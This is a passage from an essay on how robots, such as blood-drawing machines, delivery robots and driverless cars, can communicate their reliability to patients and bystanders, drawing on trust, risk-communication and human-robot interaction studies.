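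Collecting those outcomes is also harder with patients than with objects. *SAFE* used 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks on a real arm, but no hospital could let a robot miss veins on purpose to train its alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It measures how unusual the model's features are and whether successive plans agree. The robots in all these experiments handled objects, mostly in simulation, so it is unknown how well such alarms would work on a person's body.

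### Reporting the limits of testing instead

A robot could report the limits of its testing instead of estimating its chance of success. To say "Nobody has tested me on children," it only has to compare the patient's age with a list of the ages it was tested on. The statement remains true even if the robot is bad at judging its own chances, and a hospital can check it against the trial's records.

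Several researchers have built related ideas into robots. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the lowest score on a factor means that part of the task is entirely outside the robot's competence. Cao (2023) works on *assumption-alignment tracking*, in which a robot monitors whether the assumptions behind its design still hold.

This is a good answer for a single-task machine like Aletta, because a short list covers most of what its testers left out. Nobody can write such a list for a household robot that runs on a foundation model, because every kitchen differs from the test kitchens in some way. *SAFE* argues that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive for such robots, and reports that current models succeed at 30% to 60% of unfamiliar tasks. A robot that refused all of those tasks would give up 30 to 60 successes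 in every 100 attempts. That is a lot to lose if a failure only means a dropped sock, but it is reasonable if a failure could put a needle in the wrong place.

A list of limits also works only if the robot can tell when it has crossed one. A camera can't see that a patient takes blood thinners, so the robot has to get that fact from the nurse or the medical record. Many failures will happen well inside the tested range, such as missing a vein in an ordinary adult when the scan is blurred. The list gives no warning of these failures, so a probability of success would help.

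It makes sense for a robot to check first whether a case falls within the limits of its testing, and to give a probability only if it does. A robot that draws blood could tell an adult with a clear scan, "In blood draws like yours, I succeed about 95 times in 100." It should tell a child, "Nobody has tested me on children, so I can't tell you my chances," and leave the blood draw to a person.

The hospital then has to check the 95, using a table like the one for the 200 invented draws, with separate rows for patients with difficult veins. A fleet that makes 6,000 draws a day could fill the table in one day. A single humanoid that hands out 20 cups a day would need 25 days to collect 100 attempts in each of five forecast groups, and it would have to start again after any update that changed its forecasts. Until the table is full, the staff should give patients the robot's record but not its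 self-estimate.

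## What people do with reliability information

A robot's record helps patients only if they understand it and can act on it. The most direct evidence comes from *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, in which Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts real test results for robot arms doing kitchen tasks. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, most of whom had little or no experience with robots.

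Each person imagined wanting a robot to do 16 household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in the fridge. Before each task, they saw a photo and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimate of its success rate, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that similar task. They rated the robot and then watched a video of it trying. Software picked a video of a success or a failure at random, weighted by the robot's real success rate, so a robot that had succeeded in four of five trials had an 80% chance of succeeding on screen.

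| Information | Felt better informed | More comfortable with the robot | Judged the outcome better | Called it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate of its success rate | Yes | Yes, if the rate was high | Yes | 79% |
| Success rate on a similar task | Yes | Yes, if the rate was high | No | 84% |
| Robot's likely way of failing | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Past failure on a similar task | Yes | No | No | 71% |

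People became more comfortable when the reliability figures were good. The amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in comfort and trust. This is encouraging because it means a hospital can't win patients over just by telling them more about an unreliable robot.

The effect on predictions was modest. People who saw the robot's estimate predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, and predicting success only when the estimate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. However, the researchers inferred these predictions from how confident people said they were, rather than asking for them directly, and counted "neutral" as expecting failure, so people may have understood the estimates better than this score suggests.

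The "robot's estimates" were also more accurate than a real robot's would be, because they were actually the measured success rates. The study therefore shows what people do with an accurate forecast, but not whether a robot can make one.

Success rates on similar tasks did not help people predict whether the robot would succeed, perhaps because tasks that seemed similar could have very different success rates. The robot put the soup can in the fridge in four trials out of five, but put a bottle of tea in the fridge door in only one out of five. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had judged the soup task to be the most similar to the tea task. Anyone who relied on the soup record to decide about the tea was badly misled, even though the record was accurate. Nineteen participants wrote that the value of such records depended on how similar the tasks were.

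When people gave the robot their top confidence rating, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%, which Sheidlower and colleagues take as a possible sign of overconfidence. This is weak evidence, because only one of the 16 tasks had a stated rate above 80%. If someone had given the top rating only to the eight tasks at 80% or more, the average would still have been just 82.5%.

### Why people want to know how it fails

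Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable or better at predicting, yet most people wanted them. The descriptions can show differences between tasks that have the same success rate. The robot failed once in five attempts both at putting away the soup and at moving a pot from the stove to the sink. With the soup, it froze while holding the can. With the pot, it failed to get a grip and pushed the pot towards the edge of the stove, which would matter much more to someone with a toddler in the kitchen.

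Sheidlower and colleagues also questioned 14 people in a university lobby who had watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf and regularly fail. One wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another mentioned a can landing on a ceramic floor. Three said the robot should be roughly as capable as a person. The group was too small to show which kind of information matters most, but their worries were about harm, which a success rate doesn't measure.

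The online study scored people only on whether they expected success, so it could not have shown much benefit from failure descriptions. It would be fairer to ask them what they would move out of the way, or when they would step in. For a blood draw, a failure description would tell the patient what a miss involves, usually a second needle and perhaps a bruise.

### How to word the number

Participants in this study saw every rate written as a success rate, such as "4/5 times, or 80% of the time". The researchers left other formats to later work, so the best evidence on wording comes from medicine.

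A *natural frequency* states a risk as a count of people, such as 5 in 100. It helps most when one probability depends on another. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 doctors what a positive test result meant for a patient. About 10% of their answers were right when the problem gave percentages, and 46% when it gave counts. A nurse faces the same problem when a robot raises an alarm. If she hears only percentages, she may think that an alarm probably means trouble. Counts like those in the earlier example of 1,000 draws show her that most alarms are false.

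An *icon array* shows the count as a picture, such as 100 small figures with 5 coloured in. *Using icon arrays to communicate medical risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) found that these pictures improved people's understanding whether or not they were good with numbers. For a patient who is anxious or reads little of the local language, a card with an icon array may work better than a paragraph.

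People react differently to the same result described as a success or a failure, even when it is given as counts. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, had people choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those told how many patients out of 100 would live, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those told how many would die. Surgery carried a higher risk of immediate death, and the second wording drew attention to it. Robot developers nearly always publish success rates, so patients who hear only the developer's figure hear the more favorable description. Patients should therefore be told both the successes and the failures.

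Comparisons can mislead too. In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The relative risk had doubled, but the absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. A manufacturer that advertises a robot as "halving missed veins" might mean a fall from 20 in 100 to 10, or from 2 to 1. A patient might be willing to wait an hour for the robot in the first case but not in the second.

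Words without numbers are the worst way to report reliability. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 heart patients about side effects of their own medicine. Patients who read that constipation was "common", the official European term for a risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, put their chance at 34% on average. Those given the figure of 2.5% put it at 8%, still too high but much closer. The robots that Conlon and colleagues tested reported confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". A patient who hears "good confidence" may think of 99% when the engineer who chose the label meant 75%. Staff who have learned what a label means could still use it as a quick signal, but patients need the number.

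By these standards, the statement for Aletta's patients at the end of the section on failure rates needs some editing. It rightly gives its main result as counts that add up to 100, but it later switches to 1,000 people and then to 400. Patients could compare the hospital's own record with the trial more easily if the hospital said that the first needle had worked for 88 in every 100 people so far, and then added that this was based on only 400 people.

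### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. These results are relevant to hospitals, which may fear that patients will lose trust if told that 400 people is not many.

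Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, which compared balanced messages on subjects such as vaccines with persuasive ones. People who were already sceptical trusted the balanced messages more. Sceptical patients may be the ones a hospital most wants to reach, since those who are keen on robots will probably accept one anyway.

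These experiments were about statistics and policy, and a reader has less at stake than a patient. There is less research on machines that report their own uncertainty. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes people sorting images with the help of two programs, both right 80% of the time, that requested help when their confidence was low. One was much better at predicting its own errors. People trusted that program about 40% more, and the team performed about 5% better with it. Each of the two rounds had only eight participants, all recruited at the researchers' own laboratory, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

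The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues in which showing a program's confidence did not raise trust, because people based their trust on how often the program was right. The 2025 researchers suspect that the earlier program's confidence figures were too poor to be worth attention. If so, patients will not lose trust in a robot for saying "I'm not sure" as long as it says so at the right moments. They would be right to trust it less if it were often unsure for no reason.

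### What people see the robot do

A patient who has been told that a robot succeeds 89 times in 100 may then watch it miss another patient's vein. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured how much seeing one failure affects people's view of a robot's reliability. They gave 326 online participants $10 each. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 on either a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or a coin toss, and said how confident they were in their choice. The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or a failure followed immediately by a success. The other two always showed successes.

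The researchers combined the bet and the confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to 5 (very confident in choosing the robot). The table shows how much the score changed after a failure. Each group had about 30 people.

| What the robot did | Average change |
|---|---|
| Failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
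| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

People minded clumsiness more than the robot smoothly doing the wrong thing. In the flask case, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, because the difference between the five groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for several tests. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for hospitals, because a robot that fumbles a pill bottle would look worse than one that smoothly delivers another patient's pills, which is far more dangerous. Staff should therefore describe wrong-object errors explicitly, because patients may not recognise them.

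Trust also came back quickly. After two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen an uncorrected failure averaged 3.88, against 4.58 for the rest. A simple rule of probability suggests that this was too generous. If someone starts with no idea how good a robot is, so that every success rate seems equally likely, then after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

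$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

One failure and two successes give an estimated reliability of 3/5, or 60%. That is enough to prefer the robot to a coin toss, but hardly enough to be confident in it. Three successes and no failures give 80%.

By the same rule, a patient who knows that the robot succeeded with 89 of the last 100 people and then sees it fail once should lower their estimate of its reliability only from about 88% to 87%. Someone who doesn't know the robot's record would drop from 50% to 33%. In principle, then, disclosing the record keeps patients from losing confidence in a good robot after one unlucky failure, or regaining it in a bad one after two lucky successes.

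It is doubtful that people use a record in this way. Violette and colleagues did not give participants a record. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people stake money on forecasts by either a computer program or a human. Those who had watched the program work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The mistakes apparently influenced them more than the program's better overall record. To prepare patients for errors, a nurse could tell them before the first draw that they may see the robot miss someone today, and that about 5 misses in 100 is normal.

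People who saw the robot fail and then succeed in the same video bet no differently from people who saw only a success. Forgiving the failure makes sense when the task involves a bottle and a bin, but not when it involves a needle, because a patient is pricked twice if the robot fails and then succeeds.

### Doubting a robot and obeying it anyway

A person can understand that a robot is unreliable and still do what it asks. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to lunch at a friend's house, where only a robot was home because the friend was late. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong selections and drove in the wrong direction. It then asked everyone to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and log into the friend's laptop with a password it gave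 them.

People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they obeyed it. Obedience did vary with the nature of the request, such as whether its effects could be undone.

The participants' reasons for following the robot's instructions make their compliance weaker evidence of trust. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a later paper by Salem and colleagues, reports that 26 of the 40 described something like an autopilot, in which they simply followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have had this in mind, since nobody asked about it directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and may have poured juice on a plant because the university seemed to want it.

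The best-known experiment of this kind, Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), made the situation seem more dangerous. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room, sometimes entering the wrong room and driving in circles on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm, and the robot pointed volunteers to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked door they had come in through. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the study had 42 volunteers, mostly students, and people followed the robot however badly it had guided them earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

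The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot, since a machine labelled for emergencies might well lead them to an exit that visitors don't know about. But disclosure failed in what was close to a direct test of it. An experimenter had told some of the volunteers that the robot had broken down, and they followed it too.

Online simulations produced different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes one in which a robot offered to lead people out of a building by one route. In some versions, a crowd ran the other way.

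| Situation | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% |

Here people took the robot's mistakes into account, especially when other people's behaviour gave them an alternative. When the robot pointed the way instead of leading, only 27% followed it, even when it had made no mistake and there was no crowd. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) also found, in virtual mazes, that people followed a robot less after it had been slow or had failed. Wagner calls the attempts to confirm such simulations with physical robots "mixed".

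One explanation is that smoke and alarms leave people less able to weigh what they know. Another is that people at a computer feel free to ignore a robot, while people in a laboratory feel obliged to cooperate. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to partly separate the two explanations. The robot tells people beforehand that they may leave by any exit and has them practise doing so. If they still follow it away from a marked exit, they must have known they had a choice.

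Laboratory results on faulty robots are also hard to repeat. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, reports two studies with 160 people. In the first, people built a toy with a robot's guidance, and those whose robot made a mistake trusted it less. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one whose robot made no mistake would have about a 63% chance of giving the higher trust rating. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to work with the robot again. In the second study, people walked up to a robot and stopped where they felt comfortable, and they stood closer to one that had just knocked things over. Flook and colleagues suspect that people feel too safe in a laboratory for its results to reveal much about trust.

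Whether patients obey a robot out of trust, politeness or habit makes little difference to them, because they get the needle in each case. A hospital therefore can't assume that patients who sit down have considered the miss rate the hospital gave them. It also has to make refusing easy, for example by having staff ask "Would you like the robot or me?" instead of pointing to the robot's chair. If a patient sits down but rates their trust at 3 out of 10, staff should ask whether they felt able to say no.

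### Setting expectations low

Hospitals might be tempted to undersell a robot so that people aren't disappointed. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama gave each participant high or low expectations of a pet robot, either the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. People who expected less were less disappointed afterwards and judged the robot more competent. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would see what they had been led to expect. The study had only 24 participants, about six for each combination of robot and expectation, so the result needs repeating.

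If lower expectations do make patients happier with a robot, manufacturers have a selfish reason not to boast. That doesn't justify exaggerating the risk. If a hospital says its robot misses 15 veins in 100 when it misses 5, the patients who use it will be pleasantly surprised, but some others will choose a nurse who misses more often than the robot does. A hospital can lower expectations truthfully by describing the robot's scope, such as by saying "It draws blood and does nothing else."

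### Anxiety and refusal

Telling patients about risks in detail may not make them more anxious, though doctors have long worried that it will. In *Who's afraid of informed consent?*, Kerrigan, Thevasagayam and colleagues (1993) gave 96 men awaiting a hernia operation either simple information or a detailed list of what could go wrong. The detailed list did not significantly increase anxiety. Hernia repair is routine, and men who had already agreed to it may have been hard to unsettle, but a robot missing a vein is a much smaller threat than the complications on that list.

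Information changes some decisions. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) combined 105 trials with about 31,000 people. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their benefits and harms. Patients who saw the probabilities were about twice as likely to have an accurate idea of their risk. They were also about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, with no sign that their health or satisfaction suffered. Disclosure therefore leads some patients to refuse, and some of those patients probably avoided an operation they didn't want.

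How staff describe the needle may affect patients' distress more than the failure rate does. Varelmann, Pancaro and colleagues (2010), in *Nocebo-induced hyperalgesia during local anesthetic injection*, studied 140 women about to have an injection in the back. Staff told half of them that the anaesthetic would numb the area and keep them comfortable, and told the other half to expect a big bee sting. The typical pain score was 3 out of 10 in the first group and 5 in the second. A nurse can give the robot's miss rate in full a few minutes before the blood draw, then avoid talking about stings as the robot lines up the needle.

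None of these trials involved a robot, and a robot may alarm people in ways that a surgeon doesn't. For example, a patient who accepts that nurses miss 5 veins in 100 may not accept the same rate from a robot.

### From a video to a needle

Findings about what people understand probably carry over best from a screen to a clinic. Wagner reports that people interpreted a guide robot's gestures about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person. The evidence on "common" side effects came from patients who were taking the medicine. A hospital can therefore be fairly sure that "5 in 100" will work better than "good confidence" at the robot's chair.

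Ratings of trust and comfort carry over less well to patients. Sheidlower's participants only imagined a robot in their kitchen, and Violette's risked $2. A patient could lose blood, time and some dignity, and may be sore from the first needle for a day or two. Someone who forgives a dropped bottle after two good videos may not forgive a bruise as easily, so patients' trust would probably recover more slowly than it did in the betting study. The ranking of failures could also change, since a freeze is more alarming with a needle in the arm.

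Findings about behaviour carry over least well from online studies to real settings. In the evacuation studies, people at their computers often abandoned a faulty robot, while people in a real corridor followed one. A clinic is more like the corridor, since it has uniforms, a queue and a member of staff waiting for an answer. Online studies therefore probably overstate how readily patients will act on a high failure rate.

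A clinic that already uses a blood-drawing robot could test whether reliability information changes patients' choices. It would randomly give patients either the usual invitation or a card with the robot's record, the staff's record and the waiting times. Before patients sat down, staff would ask them how many of the next 100 people like them would have a vein missed by the robot, record whether they chose the robot or a person, and measure their anxiety. The clinic could then repeat the trial with staff offering both options in the same tone and from the same desk. If more patients with difficult veins chose a person in the second trial, the way staff had originally offered the options had been keeping them from acting on what they knew.

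## Whether disclosure can work for bystanders

Bystanders have less opportunity than patients to act on what a robot tells them about its reliability. A patient waiting to have blood drawn can read a card, ask a question and choose a nurse instead. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the pavement was not asked whether she wanted it there, usually has nobody to question, and has very little time. In one of the street-crossing experiments described below, a simulated car began to brake 35 metres away and took about six seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian would have to notice a message, read it and decide whether to believe it, and often she could only wait or step aside in response.

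Some bystanders can't use a robot's warnings. A toddler can't read, a blind man can't see a warning light, and someone with a walking frame may not get out of the way in time. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, found that they needed more than the usual signals of what a robot will do next to feel safe near it. It recommends telling them whether the robot has sensors, what these record and why, and having people with disabilities test robots before companies deploy them in public.

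### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The engineers' association IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the thinking behind the draft in *IEEE P7001*. The draft grades a system's transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each group of people, including the general public and bystanders. The paper's example is an imaginary vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals.

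| Level for the public | Requirement | The hospital cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People are unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and it identifies itself at the start of an interaction | It looks like a machine, and lights and sounds show what it is doing |
| 2 | People get warnings and information about the data it collects | Visible cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what it stores |

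Winfield and colleagues think level 2 is enough for the cleaner. Higher levels of the standard generally require a system to answer people's questions, according to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024). This requirement suits someone who lives with a robot better than someone who passes it once.

None of these requirements for the public includes a failure rate. The omission follows from the draft's definition of transparency as honest information about the *causes* of what a system does. A visitor might learn why the cleaner stopped, but not how often it runs over people's feet. Certifiers get the evidence from testing, and accident investigators get logs of what the robot sensed and did. Somebody could work out a failure rate from those logs.

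A manufacturer can also comply with P7001 without telling bystanders anything, because a system needs to reach only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to claim only that a system is "compliant with P7001", and want manufacturers to list the level for each group.

Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues tried out the standard's requirements for users and bystanders in a mock hardware store (*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, 2024). Their robot had explanatory signs beside it and gave more information than usual. Before letting go of a bottle, it said, "I will open my hand now." This announcement comes at the right moment and lets the customer know what to do, though it contains no statistics.

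### When a pavement robot gets stuck or goes wrong

Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2025) also tested whether passers-by want to know what a robot is unsure about. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, they put a robot that resembled a delivery robot in three public places over nine days and staged situations in which it got stuck, for example at a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look saw the robot's view with the confusing object coloured in, and a request for help that they could answer aloud.

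In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people, but engagement did not rise significantly, so they tried a beep. They had avoided spoken requests because people in an earlier laboratory study found them impolite.

Ignoring the robot was sensible, since its puddle was not the passers-by's problem. But if most people ignore a robot that needs help, designers of a robot that might hurt people can't rely on bystanders' curiosity. A message behind a lens near the ground also excludes anyone who can't bend or see.

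A plainer display may not work much better. In an online study, Cumbal and colleagues showed people a delivery robot that displayed its confidence. The display made the robot seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most of the other measures, and participants disagreed about whether it was useful.

After an error, people may also need to know who was in control. On 13 September 2022, police taped off the pavement outside Hollywood High School in Los Angeles after a hoax report of a shooter. A Serve Robotics delivery robot rolled up to the tape and seemed unable to handle it. A cameraman lifted the tape and the robot went through, according to WTAM's *Food Delivery Robot Rolls Right Through An Active Crime Scene* (2022). A video of it drew more than 650,000 views on Twitter and started a debate about whether the technology was ready.

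A human supervisor decided to send the Serve robot across the crime scene tape. Serve told Gizmodo that its robots normally turn back at such tape, and that the supervisor believed the robot was being waved through. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022) accordingly attributed the error to humans. Yu and colleagues, who study such robots, still wrote in 2025 that the robot "decided to cross into a crime scene".

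The first level of IEEE 7001 would not have prevented this misunderstanding. Everyone could see that the machine was a robot, which is probably why they assumed it was driving itself. A light that showed when a person was steering would have helped, as would a public account of the incident with the robot's logs. The logs matter because Serve had an interest in whether the supervisor or the software was blamed. A company might prefer to blame a supervisor to protect its software's reputation, or the software to protect its staff.

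### What pedestrians do with a car's display

Studies of driverless cars provide better evidence on behaviour, because researchers can measure when a pedestrian steps into the road. Many designers have proposed *external displays*, which use lights, text or projections to show people outside the car what it is about to do.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and Lee (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when such a display is wrong. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a simulator that projected a virtual street around them. The display signalled that the car would give way. One group saw this signal a second before the car began to brake, and another saw it a second after. People trusted the car more with a display than without one, and those who saw the early signal crossed sooner.

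The display then failed, showing that the car would give way when it did not. The first time this happened, 35% of the people in these two groups walked into the road. The groups did not differ significantly, so delaying the signal until the car was already braking did not solve the problem. Trust fell after the failure, but a real pedestrian might already have been killed.

These people had reason to trust the display, which had been right every time until then. A more reliable display could make each failure more dangerous, because people would have more reason to follow it. If a display were wrong once in 1,000 crossings, on a road with 2,000 crossings a day, it would be wrong twice a day. If 35% of people followed it each time, about five a week would step in front of a moving car. The real share might be lower, because people may take more risks in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt.

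Even without such a display, pedestrians can go by the car's movement. In a headset experiment with 30 people, *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, 2024) found that participants could tell from a car's braking whether it would give way, and crossed more often when it did. A display therefore adds little safety if it merely repeats what the braking shows, and can be deadly if it contradicts the braking. Warnings can also cause overtrust. In Colley (2021), cars warned pedestrians about other traffic, and the 20 participants liked the idea but relied on the warnings too much.

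One possible remedy is for the car to show its uncertainty. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 people, mostly students and young professionals, who wore headsets and physically walked across a virtual street at night. Everyone tried four versions, and in each the car stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In two versions, a screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In the other two, there was no number, and the car showed its uncertainty by slowing down, speeding up a little and then stopping, with sharper changes of speed when its confidence was meant to be low.

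People trusted the car more and felt safer when it showed its confidence as a number, and also when its confidence was high. Some of the number's apparent effect may have come from the braking, because the cars with numbers also braked more smoothly. On average, people judged the cars with numbers to be more certain at 20% confidence than the hesitant cars at any level, so the braking probably influenced their judgments at least as much as the number did.

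The interviews show that people can easily misread a percentage in the street. Seven people took it for the car's certainty and six for its accuracy in detecting them. Four thought it was the battery level, and one at first mistook the display for an advertisement. The hesitant braking was no clearer. Seven people saw it as a sign of uncertainty, but others thought the car had a fault or had changed its mind.

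Fifteen people thought it useful for cars to communicate uncertainty, and eight thought it unnecessary, one of whom said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." The experiment doesn't show whether the numbers led to better decisions, because the researchers had made them up and the car stopped every time. Crossing was as safe when the number was 20% as when it was 90%.

### Instructions instead of percentages

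One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. Both treated the percentage as an instruction, but they disagreed about whether a high one meant they should cross.

The second participant was closer to the right answer. If 90% were the chance that a car would stop, one car in ten would keep going. Even at 99.9%, a pedestrian who stepped out in front of 1,000 cars should expect one not to stop. If she instead waited six seconds for each car to stop, the waiting would take 100 minutes in total. So pedestrians should wait until the car has stopped, whatever percentage they could read at a glance. The designer can work this out in advance and leave the percentage off the car.

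But "walk" is also an instruction, and 35% of people obeyed it and walked into the road when it was wrong. A mistaken "walk" can kill someone, whereas a mistaken "keep clear" delays them for a few seconds. A robot or car should therefore tell people to keep clear when it has reason to, but never invite them into its path while it is still moving. An early signal allows faster crossings, but the time saved isn't worth the risk.

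A warning such as "Keep clear, I may not see you" is better than "Keep clear" because it gives the reason. Stickers on the back of lorries also give a reason when they tell cyclists that if they can't see the driver in the mirror, the driver can't see them. A cyclist can apply that rule to every lorry she meets, which she couldn't do with a detection rate.

Bystanders, like nurses, may stop noticing a robot's frequent warnings or take the absence of a warning as an all-clear. Luo and colleagues describe an attempt by Faas and colleagues to use the absence of a signal as a warning. Their car had one light to show that it was driving itself and another to show that it would give way. If the second stayed off, pedestrians were meant to conclude that the car had misjudged the situation or had a fault. This could work for people who had learned what the lights meant, but a tourist or a six-year-old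 would not know.

The warning is also somewhat unfair, because it makes bystanders responsible for protecting themselves from a robot they never chose to deal with, and a company could use it to blame them after a collision. Toddlers will ignore it anyway. So "Keep clear" is acceptable only on a robot that is already safe around someone who does nothing to avoid it, which is a matter for certification. If a pavement robot may fail to detect a child, it should be slow and light enough not to injure her when it bumps into her. If that is impossible, it should not be on the pavement.

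### What the neighbourhood is owed

A passer-by can do little with a robot's failure rate, but one who lives on the street can ask the council to limit how many robots use the pavement, keep them away from a school, or ban them. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so a public decision like this is the nearest substitute. The people who make it need roughly the same information as a patient, including the robots' record and the alternatives, such as a courier on a bicycle.

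This is a strong argument for public reporting. Public reporting also answers the participant in Luo and colleagues' study who said that the car "should not be hiding things from pedestrians", because a company can publish its record without displaying it on the car. It also fits the stated aims of IEEE 7001, which according to GlobalSpec (2021) include helping the public understand who is responsible when autonomous systems fail.

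Residents may have to search for delivery robots' safety records themselves. MuckRock's *Serve delivery robot reports* is a request to the Los Angeles police for any incident reports and residents' complaints about the robots. Everyone else mostly sees videos of the worst moments. When a delivery robot crashed through a glass bus shelter in Chicago, the company said it took the matter very seriously and was in contact with local stakeholders, 404 Media reported. A resident could not tell from the video whether such a crash happens once in 10,000 deliveries or once in 10 million. Published crash records for driverless cars show that companies can report both the incidents and the distance driven.

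A public record won't protect everyone by itself. A council might accept a low average risk that falls mostly on a few wheelchair users, who are easily outvoted, and tourists can't vote there. The record should therefore give separate figures for people with disabilities and for children, as far as anyone can count them. The city should publish rates rather than counts, so that a large fleet doesn't look worse than a small, careless one just because it has more robots. It should also check companies' reports against residents' complaints. Few pedestrians would read the record, but journalists and disability groups would, and councillors would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the risks.

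### A robot in a hospital corridor

A robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor might pass staff, visitors and patients. No single message about its reliability could suit all of them, so the hospital has to divide the information according to how much time people have.

| Channel | Time to take it in | What it should convey |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | A second or two | Where the robot is going and that it is giving way: it keeps to one wall, slows at corners and stops early |
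| Light and voice | A few seconds | What to do now: a quiet sound while it moves, and "Turning left, please wait" before a turn |
| Posted notice | A minute | What the robot does, what it may not detect, who may be steering and whom to call |
| Public record | As long as the reader likes | How often it has touched or hurt people, which people, and what the hospital changed afterwards |

Motion comes first because a child or someone who doesn't speak the language can understand it. The sound is for people who can't see the robot, and it has to be distinct from the alarms on the ward. The notice should hang at both ends of the corridor, low enough to read from a wheelchair. The receptionist should tell blind visitors what it contains. It might read:

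> A robot carries linen along this corridor. It should stop if you are in its way, but it may not detect a white cane. A blue light means staff are steering it from another room. It uses cameras to find its way and does not keep the pictures. If it worries you or gets in your way, you can call extension 4410 and we will stop it. Its safety record is at the main desk and on our website.

The notice includes the problem with white canes, because a blind visitor who knows about it can ask someone to walk with him. It leaves out the failure rate, because most visitors would walk down the corridor whatever the rate was.

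The hospital knows that the robot touches people with white canes more often only because staff kept a record. Suppose that in six months the robot passed people 180,000 times and touched 12 of them, without injuring anyone. The overall rate was low, at one touch in 15,000 passes. But 600 of the passes and 3 of the touches involved someone with a white cane, so the rate for these people was one in 200, or 75 times the average. Three touches are few, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 970 to one in 70, but even one in 970 is far worse than one in 15,000.

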